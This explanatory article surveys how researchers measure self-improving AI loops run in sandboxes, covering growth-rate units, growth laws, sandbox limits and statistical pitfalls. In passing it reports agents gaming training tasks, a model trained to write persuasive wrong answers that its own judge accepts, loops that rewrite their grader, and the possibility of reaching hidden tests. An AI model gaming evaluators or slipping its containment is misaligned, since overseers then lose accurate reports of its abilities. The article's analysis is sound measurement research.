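# Measuring self-improving AI systems in sandboxes: growth rates, responses to limits, and what the results say about open-ended settings

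## Self-improvement loops and the limits they run under

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps produce a better version of itself, which then helps produce the next. The idea was mostly theoretical for decades, but in the 2020s researchers began building small working versions around large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots and coding assistants. In these self-improvement loops, the system repeatedly proposes changes to itself, tests them, and keeps some for the next round. Researchers usually run the loops in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with restricted resources and permissions.

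The restrictions serve safety and also make measurement possible, because a system's speed of improvement can't be measured if its tasks and budget keep changing. But a restriction can also slow the self-improvement loop or hide some of what it would do without the restriction. Any speed of self-improvement measured in a sandbox therefore applies to one system under one set of limits.

### One round of a loop

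A coding assistant that fixes bugs consists of a language model and a harness. The model's weights are the billions of numbers it acquired in training. The harness is the ordinary program code around the model that writes its prompts, gives it tools, stores its notes and sets how many attempts it gets. If the harness offers only a command line and an editor that shows or replaces whole files, the assistant has to write out all two thousand lines of a file to correct one, and it occasionally damages something in the process.

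A round of the loop starts from the records of such failures. The system reads its logs, proposes a remedy, such as an editor that can show a range of lines and replace a single string, and writes it into its own harness. The loop then runs the modified assistant on sixty bug-fixing tasks. If the old version solved twelve and the new one solves fifteen, the loop keeps the new one and starts the next round from it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a similar loop in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, and their system did make this change to its editor. Their rule for keeping versions is looser, though. Every version that still runs and can still edit code enters an archive, and later rounds may start from any of them, even one whose score fell.

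The weights stay fixed in this example, which is common but not necessary. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) covers experiments with fixed weights and experiments that update them. In Agent Plasticity, by Singh and colleagues, each round inherits tools, skills and notes, while the weights and the improvement protocol stay fixed. In MASS, by Lee and colleagues, the loop updates both workflows and weights, and the updated model serves as optimizer and evaluator in the next cycle.

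The assistant also does two jobs, fixing other people's bugs and rewriting its own harness. The improver is the part of the system that proposes changes, as distinct from the part that solves tasks. In the Darwin Gödel Machine a single agent does both. The design assumes, as Zhang and colleagues state, that an agent that gets better at coding tasks also gets better at modifying itself, because modifying itself is a coding task. The assumption is much weaker outside programming. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that learning to write better poetry would not make an agent better at editing its own code. Their system has a task agent and a meta agent (their name for the improver) inside one program, and the meta agent can rewrite both.

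*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of change by what they alter. A task-local correction alters one answer without changing the system. A persistent change alters something the system retains, such as a prompt, a tool or the weights. A structural change alters the improver, and a criterion change alters the evaluator or the definition of success. One edit can belong to several kinds. The new editor, for example, is a persistent change, and because the same agent uses it to rewrite itself, it is also a structural change. Permission to edit the improver does not guarantee that an edit will make it better.

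In the example, the score on the sixty tasks decides which versions survive, so it is the development signal. After fifty rounds, the surviving version has been selected fifty times on the same sixty tasks, so its score there is poor evidence of how well it fixes bugs in general. Measuring that requires an audit, which uses tasks and a grader that played no part in choosing changes. Fresh tasks do not help much if the judge that guided the search also grades them, because the judge will repeat its systematic errors. Chen and colleagues cite a self-play study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its outputs while the hidden accuracy stayed the same.

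An audit of the finished system supports the claim that the final version is better than the first, but it doesn't establish whether the gains accumulated from round to round or whether the system became better at improving itself. Writers often conflate these three claims. Only the last is strictly recursive, since a loop whose improver never changes can satisfy the other two.

### From proof to testing

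The subject began with an argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good, a British statistician, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

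Good's argument implies that machines will keep improving, but not how fast. It leaves out the possibility that each improvement is harder to find than the last. If the improver gets 10% better while the remaining improvements become twice as hard to find, the loop will slow down. Good also did not describe how a machine could tell a good change from a bad one.

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, supplied a mechanism, and a very demanding one. A Gödel machine starts with a problem solver, which may be mediocre, and a proof searcher. It also holds a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its rewards, its own initial code and whatever its designers know about the environment. Its aim is to maximize a utility function, typically the expected sum of future rewards,

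u = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) ],

where t is the present step, T is the end of the machine's life, r is the reward at each step, and the expectation depends on the current state of the machine and its surroundings. The proof searcher looks for a program that would rewrite the machine's code, together with a proof of one particular theorem: that running this rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the code as it is. Once it finds such a pair, the machine executes the rewrite, which may replace anything, the proof searcher included.

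An unchanged machine would go on searching, so the value of "leaving the code as it is" already includes every better rewrite that it might find later. A rewrite that passes is therefore better than waiting, which is why Schmidhuber could show that the machine does not get stuck on changes that look good only in the short run. This guarantee depends on the machine's axioms. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, so a Gödel machine must ignore improvements whose usefulness it cannot prove. A real one, with finite time and memory, must also ignore those that it cannot prove in time.

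Requiring proof that a change will help rules out nearly everything of interest in systems built on language models. No one can prove that a new tool will help a coding assistant, because the effect depends on how the model reacts. Zhang and colleagues observe that a testing tool tuned for one setup may confuse the agent in another. Their Darwin Gödel Machine drops the proof requirement and runs each new version on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with automatic scoring. STOP, an earlier system by Zelikman and colleagues, also relied on measured results. Its improver optimizes a program against a utility function and then receives its own code as the program to optimize. *Dalek* (2026), a paper on agent design, reports that average performance in STOP rose over the iterations with GPT-4 and fell with weaker models. Self-improving systems have meanwhile moved from editing prompts to editing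 workflows, then harness code, and then the optimizer's own code.

Replacing proof with testing made the loop practical but removed the guarantee that each change is an improvement. Benchmark scores are noisy, so a change can score well by luck. A loop that always builds on the current best version can also get stuck in a dead end that a Gödel machine would have used proof to get past. The archive in the Darwin Gödel Machine is a remedy for dead ends. Lucky scores are harder to deal with, which is why the audit has to be done outside the loop.

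### What a sandbox holds fixed

Here, a limit is any constraint on the loop's budget, tasks or network access, or on what it may edit or see. Limits on self-modification are older than language models. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) described a control system that rewrites itself within bounds set by its mission, architecture and resources. The system was not allowed to rewrite how it manages its motivations, because a system that could edit its motivations might then break its designers' constraints. The limits in current experiments are more mundane, and each reduces what researchers can observe.

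| Limit | What it protects | What it keeps out of view |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tasks | Scores from different rounds stay comparable | Whether the system could find useful problems for itself; any growth beyond what the tasks can register |
| Frozen model weights | Gains must come from the harness, and rounds stay affordable | Gains from retraining the model, and their effect on the improver |
| Budget in money, time or rounds | Runs end, and different loops can compete on equal terms | The course of the curve after the cut-off |
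| Restricted editing rights | The grader and the selection rule stay out of the system's reach | Whether the system would improve those parts or corrupt them |
| Hidden test data | The audit stays independent of the loop's choices | Progress between rounds, if researchers open the tests only at the end |
| No network | Outside systems stay safe, and the system cannot look up answers | What the system would do with outside information, tools and computing power |

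The Hyperagents experiments ran under all of these limits. Agent-written code ran in containers with a restricted workspace, no general access to the external network, and caps on time, memory and computation. The model and the tasks were fixed. A hyperagent could rewrite its own improver but not the outer process that scores agents and selects which ones to develop further, although a preliminary side experiment let it change selection. Zhang and colleagues say that keeping the outer process fixed helps stability and safety but also limits how fully the system can modify itself. Test tasks stayed hidden until the final evaluation, which prevented direct leakage but, as they note, did not stop an agent from gaming the training tasks.

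Frozen weights make a growth curve harder to interpret than any other limit in the table does. When the curve flattens, the improver may have stopped producing new ideas, or the harness may already be getting most of what it can out of the model. These explanations predict different results for a loop that could retrain its model, but a run with frozen weights cannot distinguish them. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper keeps the weights frozen because training a model is expensive, and it acknowledges that the model's abilities cap what the system can reach.

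Budgets raise a similar difficulty. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on its main benchmark lasted eighty rounds and took about two weeks, and the paper calls it an "open question" whether a longer run would have kept improving. Results also depend on which costs are counted. Agent Plasticity measures gain per dollar, including money spent on reflection and rejected edits, since a wasteful improver would look efficient if those costs were left out.

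In a self-improvement loop, "better" only has meaning relative to some evaluator. Building on this point, the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) distinguishes bounded self-refinement from open-ended recursive self-improvement. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator. Open-ended recursive self-improvement also changes the criteria or the machinery of improvement, with no fixed external standard. Hyperagents falls somewhere between the two, because it can edit its improver but not its grader. Plotting a growth curve requires a fixed grader, so the most open-ended loops are also the hardest to measure.

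### Two meanings of "response to containment"

The phrase "response to containment" can refer to how a machine behaves under control, which Good addressed in his remark about docility, or to how fast it grows, which he addressed in his idea of an intelligence explosion. Evidence about one is of little use for understanding the other.

A loop's response to a limit can mean how its rate of improvement changes when the limit changes. Researchers measure this by comparing at least two sets of runs that differ only in that limit, and auditing each set. Hyperagents compares a loop that has an archive of earlier versions with one that can build only on the latest version. On a task of predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, the median test score over five runs was 0.710 with the archive and 0.0 without it. The confidence interval without the archive ran from 0.0 to 0.560, so the restriction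 did not stop growth every time. Every run started at 0.0 because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the measured growth came from learning how to submit an answer.

A system's response to a limit, in the behavioural sense, is how it acts towards the limit itself. It may work within the limit, look for a way around it, or commit a boundary violation, which is an action that its stated limits did not permit. Researchers have to read records of tool calls, code changes and failures to find out which it did, because scores cannot show this. Zhang and colleagues monitored the code changes in the Darwin Gödel Machine and reported no sign of harmful or malicious behaviour. That finding does not depend on how quickly the system improved, or whether it improved at all.

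If a system gains access to the hidden tests, its audited score rises and the comparison of growth rates is worthless, so a growth figure must be read alongside the record of the system's behaviour. A record of good conduct also needs checking, because a system whose tasks gave it no reason to run up against its limits has provided very little evidence of what it would do if they stood in its way.

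## What can be measured: gains, rates and acceleration

Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, point out that some writers use "recursive self-improvement" to mean any feedback in which a model's abilities help to make better models, while others mean feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. The second is a much stronger claim, so the evidence a study needs depends on which meaning it uses.

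### Five claims

Chen and colleagues divide the possible claims into five. They add repeatability and compounding to the three that writers often conflate.

| Claim | What it asserts | What researchers have to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Better product | The final system beats the initial one | An audit of both systems, with the same resources for each task |
| Accumulation | Performance rises over the rounds | An audit of the version kept after each round, always on the same tasks |
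| Repeatability | The loop would produce gains again | Two or more full runs from the same start, each audited, and the spread between them |
| Better improver | A later improver produces better successors than an earlier one | A swap test: both improvers work on the same starting system with the same budget, and researchers audit the results |
| Compounding | The improver's gains themselves grow | Several swap tests along the run, with the total cost |

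Some of the first four claims can be true while others are false. A loop can end with a better coding assistant even though several rounds made it worse. It can produce steady gains in one run and fail in the next four. A later improver may do better in a swap test even though the run that produced it shows no steady rise.

The requirement of equal resources matters for the product claim. Suppose the first version of the assistant makes one attempt at each bug, and the final version makes five and picks the best. The final version will probably score higher, but letting the first version try five times could have produced the same gain. Chen and colleagues therefore want to compare the result with what the same computing budget achieves without recursion.

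Auditing one finished assistant five times isn't enough to establish repeatability, because it measures only how much that assistant's score varies, not whether a second run of the loop would have produced an assistant as good.

### From a gain to a rate

After T rounds, the total gain is the difference between two audited scores,

G = a(T) − a(0),

where a(0) belongs to the initial system and a(T) to the final one. Dividing G by what the loop consumed gives a growth rate. The divisor can be rounds, hours, dollars or a unit of computation, such as a million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). Two invented loops show how much the choice matters.

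| | Loop A | Loop B |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain | 12 points | 9 points |
| Consumed | 10 rounds, 6 hours, $300, 40 million tokens | 30 rounds, 3 hours, $90, 60 million tokens |
| Gain per round | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Gain per hour | 2 | 3 |
| Gain per $100 | 4 | 10 |
| Gain per million tokens | 0.3 | 0.15 |

Loop A improves faster per round and per token, while loop B improves faster per hour and per dollar, because loop B runs on a cheap, quick model that needs many attempts. Both rankings are correct, but a laboratory with a deadline will care more about hours, and one with a small budget will care more about dollars.

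Rounds are the weakest of these units because a round has no fixed size. *Learn Like Humans* (2026) compares the costs of two earlier loops, each run on four benchmarks. Meta Agent Search cost about $300 for 25 rounds, or about $12 per round. Gödel Agent (a language-model system, unlike Schmidhuber's machine) cost about $15 for 30 rounds, or about 50 cents per round. Rounds can also become more expensive within a run, because both loops include a growing record of earlier attempts in their prompts.

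A rate can also mislead when more computing time does not bring more progress. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten AI agents each had up to 1,000 hours of graphics-processor time to train a language model. The correlation between hours used and benchmark progress was practically zero (−0.01). Gemini 3.8 Flash used only 19 hours, yet human raters scored its model higher than those trained by Muse Spark 1.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which each used about 1,000. With so little connection between hours and results, gain per processor-hour would mostly reward agents for stopping early. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends publishing the whole learning curve and the performance after a fixed budget, which lets readers see where the gains came.

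### Which costs count

A self-improvement loop uses many of its tokens to check changes rather than generate them. In one run described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), the exchange that produced an improvement used about 15,000 tokens, and evaluation on a hundred cases used about 45 million. Because the ratio comes from a single run, only its order of magnitude is meaningful. For a 100-round run of Hyperagents, Zhang and colleagues estimate 33 million tokens for self-modification and about 51 million for evaluation. Leaving out evaluation would inflate the gain per token by a factor of 2.5 in Hyperagents and 3,000 in the other system, which could easily reverse a ranking of the two.

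The denominator of a rate should include failed attempts as well as successful ones, which is why Agent Plasticity counts the money spent on rejected edits. In *RSI Arena*, 73% of the 5,391 processor jobs finished, and the rest failed or ended early.

*SelfSearch* (2026) reports how much cheaper its improved agents are to run, and states that this figure excludes the cost of the search that found them. The figure is a fair measure of the finished agents, but it can't serve as a rate of improvement. If a search costs $200 and saves 4 cents a task, the new agent has to complete 5,000 tasks to recover that cost. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) separates the budget for running the agent from the budget for improving it, which covers search and validation.

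When an engineer restarts a crashed loop or repairs a broken version by hand, part of the gain comes from human work, which is easy to overlook. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a robotics project called FIERCE that reports 300 practice attempts per condition, a count that excludes calibration, evaluation, resets and human interventions. Hours also need a definition, because a simulator can pause while the model computes. In one simulated test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the robot moved for 8 to 76 seconds, and computation took an average of 55 minutes.

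### The scale decides the shape

Suppose a loop's audited scores over four rounds are 50, 60, 68, 74.4 and 79.5%. Whether the loop is slowing down depends on the scale. The table shows the same scores in four ways. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate, ln(p/(1 − p)). They stretch the ends of the scale, so a step from 98% to 99% counts nearly 18 times as much as a step from 50% to 51%. Tasks per failure is the average number of tasks the system attempts for each one it gets wrong.

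| Round | Score | Gain in points | Share of remaining error removed | Gain in log-odds | Tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | – | – | – | 2.00 |
| 1 | 60% | 10.0 | 20% | 0.405 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 68% | 8.0 | 20% | 0.348 | 3.13 |
| 3 | 74.4% | 6.4 | 20% | 0.313 | 3.91 |
| 4 | 79.5% | 5.1 | 20% | 0.290 | 4.88 |

Over the four rounds, the gain per round falls by half when measured in points. Each round removes the same share of the remaining error, 20%. In log-odds, the gain per round falls by only 29%, and if the pattern continued it would level off at 0.223 rather than fall to zero. The number of tasks per failure rises by 25% every round, which is exponential growth. A writer could therefore truthfully describe the loop as slowing, steady or growing exponentially, depending on the measure.

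Ord (2026) makes the same point in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* with a real case, chess programs. Their ratings in Elo, the usual rating system for players, have risen roughly linearly. But Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so the odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially.

No scale is neutral. Points make sense if every solved task is worth the same, and tasks per failure makes sense if the main burden is having a person catch the mistakes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that improvement@k, their measure of an improver, counts all points equally even though gains may be harder to get at higher scores. Researchers can at least choose the scale before they see the curve and publish the raw scores so that others can convert them to other scales.

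### Ceilings and open-ended units

A score that stops at 100% can't show sustained exponential growth. The first round of the example raised the score by a fifth, from 50 to 60%. If every round did so, the scores would run 50, 60, 72, 86.4 and 103.7%, so the fourth round is impossible. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) states more generally that if each round raises a quality score V that cannot exceed 1, the gains add up to at most 1 − V(0), the room left at the start. If the rounds continue forever, the gains must therefore shrink towards zero.

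A flattening curve is weak evidence that a loop can no longer produce improvements. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues had a coding agent revise its own fixes for 55 real software issues over four rounds, and the gains per round shrank towards zero. They point out that the remaining unsolved tasks were also fewer and harder. Chen and colleagues note that gains can shrink near a ceiling even while the improver gets better.

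Gains are also harder to confirm near a ceiling. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, the number of test runs needed to validate a further gain grows at least in inverse proportion to the remaining gap to the ceiling. Roughly, halving the gap at least doubles the number of runs. Because these runs add to the cost of each round, gain per dollar can fall even on a scale where gain per round holds steady.

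Researchers can avoid a capped scale by choosing an open-ended unit, such as the speed-up factor, which is how many times faster a program runs than a baseline. Even on this scale, there may be a limit to how fast the program can run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. A kernel that already runs at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed. The factor also depends on the baseline, and a badly written baseline makes any improvement look large.

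Another open-ended unit is the length of task that a system can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's time horizon is the best-known version. It is expensive to measure because researchers have to time people doing the tasks, and METR's present tasks go up to only 16 hours. Ord's more basic objection is that a time horizon behaves much like the number of tasks completed per failure, so it could become infinite if a system became perfectly reliable at just one fairly narrow kind of work. Researchers also have to hold other things constant, or a system could lengthen its horizon just by spending more. *cs 2881r week 6 recursive self improvement*, course notes on the forum LessWrong, fixes the success rate, cost and time, for instance at 50%, $100 and one hour.

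Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, takes the opposite approach and fixes the tasks. His unit is based on the lowest cost c of completing them at a set quality and set prices. For a single task, progress since the start is

x = ln(c(0)/c(t)),

and a weighted average over many tasks gives the overall figure. If the cost drops from $8 to $4 to $2, each halving adds 0.69. The drawback is that a task which the first version can't complete at any price has no starting cost, so the unit registers cheaper work better than new abilities.

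### A simple growth law

With an open-ended unit, it makes sense to ask whether growth speeds up as the system improves. Many models of self-improvement answer with one equation,

dA/dt = kA^s,

where A is the system's ability, t is time, k sets the overall pace, and the exponent s describes how the speed of improvement responds to the ability already reached. When A doubles, the speed is multiplied by 2^s, while the next doubling has twice as far to go. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1 − s) times as long as the one before.

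If s equals 1, every doubling takes the same time, (ln 2)/k, and growth is exponential: A(t) = A(0)e^(kt).

If s is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. With s = 0.5, each takes 1.41 times as long, and with s = 0 the system gains the same amount in every unit of time. Cunningham and colleagues call growth with s below 1 "fizzling out", which can mislead because ability still rises without limit for any s from 0 up to 1, even as the percentage growth rate falls towards zero. With s = 0.5, ability grows as the square of time.

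If s is above 1, doublings get shorter. With s = 2, each takes half as long as the last, so if the first takes ten days, the second takes five and the third two and a half, and infinitely many fit into twenty days. The equation gives infinite ability at the time

t* = A(0)^(1 − s) / ((s − 1)k).

Ord is not sure anyone in the field believes this will literally happen. Some limit that the equation leaves out would constrain growth first. One such limit is the length of a round, since the equation describes continuous growth but a loop improves in steps. If rounds cannot become shorter than some minimum, only finitely many fit before any given date. Growth may still be faster than any exponential, but it can't become infinite by a fixed date.

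Cunningham and colleagues treat the exponent as a combination of two effects. Past progress changes how hard further progress is, and better algorithms produce more capable AI, which finds the next improvements faster. They express each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Suppose that 1% better algorithms raise the speed of discovery by 0.4% directly and the AI's capability by 0.5%, and that each 1% of capability raises the speed of discovery by 0.8%. The effect through the AI is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which brings the total to 0.8. Because this is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. Their rough calibration also places real AI research below that threshold, though moving towards it. These elasticities can change during a run. If AI speeds up only one of two necessary steps, the other eventually limits the overall speed, and a period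 of acceleration ends.

Fast growth is weak evidence about the value of s, because more computing power or more staff raises k, and with it the speed, at every level of ability. A loop with s at 0.5 can improve very quickly while another with s at 1.5 is still too slow to attract attention. Burtsev, using a related model, also concludes that the slope of a benchmark curve alone cannot show whether improvements amplify one another.

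### Why a few rounds cannot settle the exponent

If a loop makes a program 1.5 times as fast over four rounds of equal length, the growth law can fit this result with any exponent, given a suitable k. The table shows three of these fits, where A is the speed-up factor.

| Round | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.24 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
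| 3 | 1.37 | 1.36 | 1.34 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 7.6 | 147 |

Neighbouring columns differ by at most about 1% up to the fourth round. By the twentieth they differ enormously, and the curve for s = 1.5 becomes infinite just before the twenty-second. To tell them apart early, researchers would have to measure each speed-up to well within 1%, and the loop would have to follow the law without any lucky or unlucky rounds. Benchmark scores are much noisier than that. On an audit of sixty tasks, a score of 68% has a standard error of about 6 points. In the earlier series, a straight line from the first score to the last passes only 3 points below the middle one, so an audit of that size could miss the slowdown.

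Longer runs help, but Ord shows that without strong assumptions about the form of the growth law, no finite stretch of measurements can confirm or rule out an explosion, because slow growth in one range can give way to faster growth in another. He would still count a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion. Rising percentage rates are not a reliable sign of an explosion. A quantity whose monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% to 30%, and kept rising that way, would outgrow every exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date.

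The exponent also depends on the unit chosen for A. In the series of scores above, tasks per failure grows exponentially, so s is 1. The logarithm of tasks per failure rises by 0.223 every round, so s is 0, though the loop and the data are the same. Squaring the unit moves any exponent halfway towards 1, so 0.5 becomes 0.75 and 2 becomes 1.5. The choice of unit can therefore change whether growth is faster than exponential. Ord shows that it doesn't change whether growth heads for infinity at a finite date, provided that both units can rise without limit together.

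Changing what t measures can matter just as much. If ability rises by 10% a round and the cost of each round also rises by 10%, perhaps because the prompts keep getting longer, growth is exponential per round but exactly linear per dollar (s = 0). If each round instead took 10% less time than the last, infinitely many rounds would fit into ten times the length of the first, and ability would grow without bound within that time.

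An exponent above 1 would not establish compounding, even if it were well measured and in a sensible unit. Chen and colleagues point out that gains can grow while the improver stays the same, if the loop happens to reach versions of the system that are easier to improve.

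## How a loop can appear to grow when it does not

A growth rate based on scores measures improvement only if a higher score means a better system. Self-improvement loops are especially likely to violate this condition because they keep whatever raised the score, regardless of the reason. Chen and colleagues analyse three ways the score can rise without the system improving. The loop can keep changes that scored well by luck, the audit can repeat the errors of the judge that guided the loop, and the loop can change its own standard of success.

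### Keeping the luckiest score

Suppose the loop that rewrites the coding assistant tries 99 changes, and none of them makes the assistant better or worse. This null loop shows how much apparent growth selection produces by itself. Each version's development score is its true ability plus a random error. Because ability never changes here, the errors alone decide which version scores highest. The loop keeps a change whenever the new version outscores the current one, so it always holds the version with the most favorable error so far.

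The first change competes with the original assistant. Neither is better, so the change wins with probability 1/2. The second change needs the largest of three errors, which has probability 1/3, and change number i needs the largest of i + 1 errors. The expected number of accepted changes among N useless ones is therefore

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1).

If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the final version outscores the original by σ × m(N + 1) on average, where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The last column below uses σ = 5 points, roughly the standard error of a 20% score on sixty tasks.

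| Useless changes tried | Expected number accepted | Expected rise in score | Rise if σ is 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.9 | 1.98σ | 9.9 points |
| 99 | 4.2 | 2.51σ | 12.5 points |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 3.24σ | 16.2 points |

After 99 useless changes, the assistant's recorded score would typically have risen from about 20% to more than 32%, with four changes accepted as improvements. The growth would also appear to slow, because the first change has an even chance of being accepted and the last has one chance in a hundred. A loop whose changes do nothing can therefore produce the quick rise and flattening that usually suggest diminishing returns.

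The rise depends on the total number of candidates the loop scores, regardless of how many rounds it takes to score them. A laboratory could therefore increase its apparent growth per round just by scoring more candidates in each round.

If a loop has not improved the system, an audit on fresh tasks will show no gain on average, as long as the audit's errors average zero for every version the loop might keep. But if researchers use the audit to choose which version to report, the false gain returns, because they are again picking the highest of several noisy scores.

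Chen and colleagues call the null loop "a reference point rather than a bound", because real loops break its assumptions in ways that can make the spurious gain smaller or larger. The calculation assumes that the errors of different versions are independent and come from the same distribution. But two assistants that differ by one line of code will mostly pass and fail the same tasks, so their errors overlap and the loop accepts fewer useless changes. If the errors overlapped completely, it would accept none. Requiring a new version to win by a minimum margin also reduces the number of useless changes accepted. However, an improver that reads the failed tasks can write changes that help only on those tasks, and the spurious gain may then exceed the figures in the table.

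The effect shows up in practice. Athanor, a system that automates research on training language models, re-evaluated 23 of its best candidates. For 19 of them, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. Without selection, chance would have produced this result for about half of them.

### Graders with the same blind spots

More tasks reduce random error but do nothing about a judge that is consistently wrong. Suppose the development judge overrates long answers, and call the number of undeserved points that it gives a system b. An audit grader may share part of this bias. If λ is the share, with 0 for a grader whose errors are unrelated and 1 for the same judge used in the same way, then

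expected audited gain − expected true gain = λ × expected change in b.

If the loop has learned to write answers that earn 20 undeserved points, an audit with λ = 0.5 will still include 10 of them in its score, no matter how many fresh tasks it contains. The formula assumes that the shared bias is linear and that the rest of the audit's error averages zero for every system the loop can select. Estimating λ is hard because it requires a reference whose errors are unrelated to the bias, such as an answer key or a test that runs the program, and open-ended tasks often have no such reference.

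*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) describes a loop that appeared to improve but did not. Small Qwen3 models answered grade-school mathematics problems, judged their own answers without seeing the solutions, and were trained to make the accepted answers more likely. With the four-billion-parameter model, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 over three runs, while true accuracy, measured against an answer key kept out of the loop, stayed at about 0.20. The judge was poor from the start, accepting 72% of answers when only 21% were right, and training then taught the model to write more persuasive wrong answers.

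A judge from another company would have reduced the false gain but not removed it. Zhou gave the same answers to Gemma and Llama models, which had played no part in training. The acceptance rates from one of the three runs imply that the measured gain would have been about 12 points with Gemma as judge and about 5 with Llama, compared with about 20 with the model's own judge. Accuracy did not rise, so λ was roughly 0.6 for Gemma and 0.25 for Llama. Even when Qwen, Llama and Gemma all had to accept an answer for it to pass, 55% of the wrong answers passed after training, up from 44% before.

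A control run supports the view that the judge's verdicts caused the inflation. Zhou kept the algorithm and data the same but rewarded correct answers instead of those the judge accepted. The gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed, and accuracy rose by about 3 points.

But the gap is not usually this large. It comes from wrong answers that the judge accepts, so it cannot exceed the error rate. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning at length. In a run that allowed reasoning, accuracy started at 84% and the gap was under 9 points. When a Gemma model both answered and judged, two of five runs showed no inflation.

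Zhou also found a way to weaken the shared bias. A judge accepted 72% of wrong answers when told only to recompute, but 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate's. This works if the judge can solve the problem and if two answers can be checked for equality. On programming problems, the smallest judge did slightly worse when it wrote its own solution first, because most of its solutions were wrong.

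The same weakness affects loops whose output has no answer key. Chen and colleagues note that for MASS, the loop that updates both workflows and weights, scores from model judges rose while scores on two benchmarks that execute the output stayed flat. One of the two external judges had also generated MASS's synthetic training tasks.

### A standard that moves

Some loops may revise their own judge, so scores from different rounds can't be compared directly. Suppose a system writes essays that its judge rates at 60. The loop rewrites the judge's marking guide, under which the same essays would get 70, and the next version of the system gets 72. The development curve rises by 12 points, but 10 of them come from the new guide. Chen and colleagues call this criterion drift. Unlike a fixed bias, it can raise the curve even if the system produces the same output in every round.

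Rescoring old versions with the new judge would expose the jump. A stricter remedy is to test every new judge against a fixed reference, such as a set of human-labelled examples, before the loop may use it. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, a system whose agents and evaluators evolve together, does this. This check shows that the new judge is no worse on the reference, but not that it grades new kinds of output correctly. The panel that scored the system's mathematical proofs included its own evolved grader. With that grader included, the evolved prover scored higher than a human-designed prover. Without it, the two were about level, at 4.03 for the evolved prover and 4.08 for the human-designed one.

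A changing judge can still be useful. In *J-Zero* (2026), one part of the system sets tasks, another solves them, and a judge, which also keeps training, grades the solutions. Scores on outside benchmarks rose through all ten iterations, by 9.47 points where answers could be verified and by 11.23 where they could not. Two earlier self-play methods peaked at the second iteration. The gain on verifiable answers is the stronger evidence, because drift in the system's own judge can't raise those scores. A judge that adapts may keep giving useful guidance as the solver improves, but researchers need a fixed measure outside the loop to check.

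### When development scores and outside scores disagree

In *ECG-RSI*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a loop that trains a model to interpret electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. In each round, the loop creates new training examples based on the model's errors on 3,000 feedback questions. It then trains three candidate models and keeps the one that performs best on a separate selection set. Seven outside benchmarks play no part in creating the examples or selecting the model.

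| Round | Errors on the feedback questions | Feedback error rate | Average on outside benchmarks | Outside gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,189 | 39.6% | 30.15 | – |
| 1 | 983 | 32.8% | 43.22 | 13.07 |
| 2 | 803 | 26.8% | 46.23 | 3.01 |
| 3 | 640 | 21.3% | 46.61 | 0.38 |

The feedback error rate fell by 6.9, 6.0 and 5.4 points, which looks like nearly steady growth, but the outside gains almost disappeared. In the last round, scores fell on four of the seven benchmarks. Wang and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.40 for the outside average in the first round, so a gain of 0.38 is hard to distinguish from none. The total gain of 16 points is still large, so the system did grow, but its growth stopped earlier than it appeared to on the feedback questions.

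Scores on the selection set were a better warning. The winning candidate's score rose by 2.42 points in the second round but by only 0.95 in the third, when the winner beat the runner-up by 0.13. The loop had never generated training examples to correct errors on this set, which may explain why scores on it tracked the outside benchmarks more closely.

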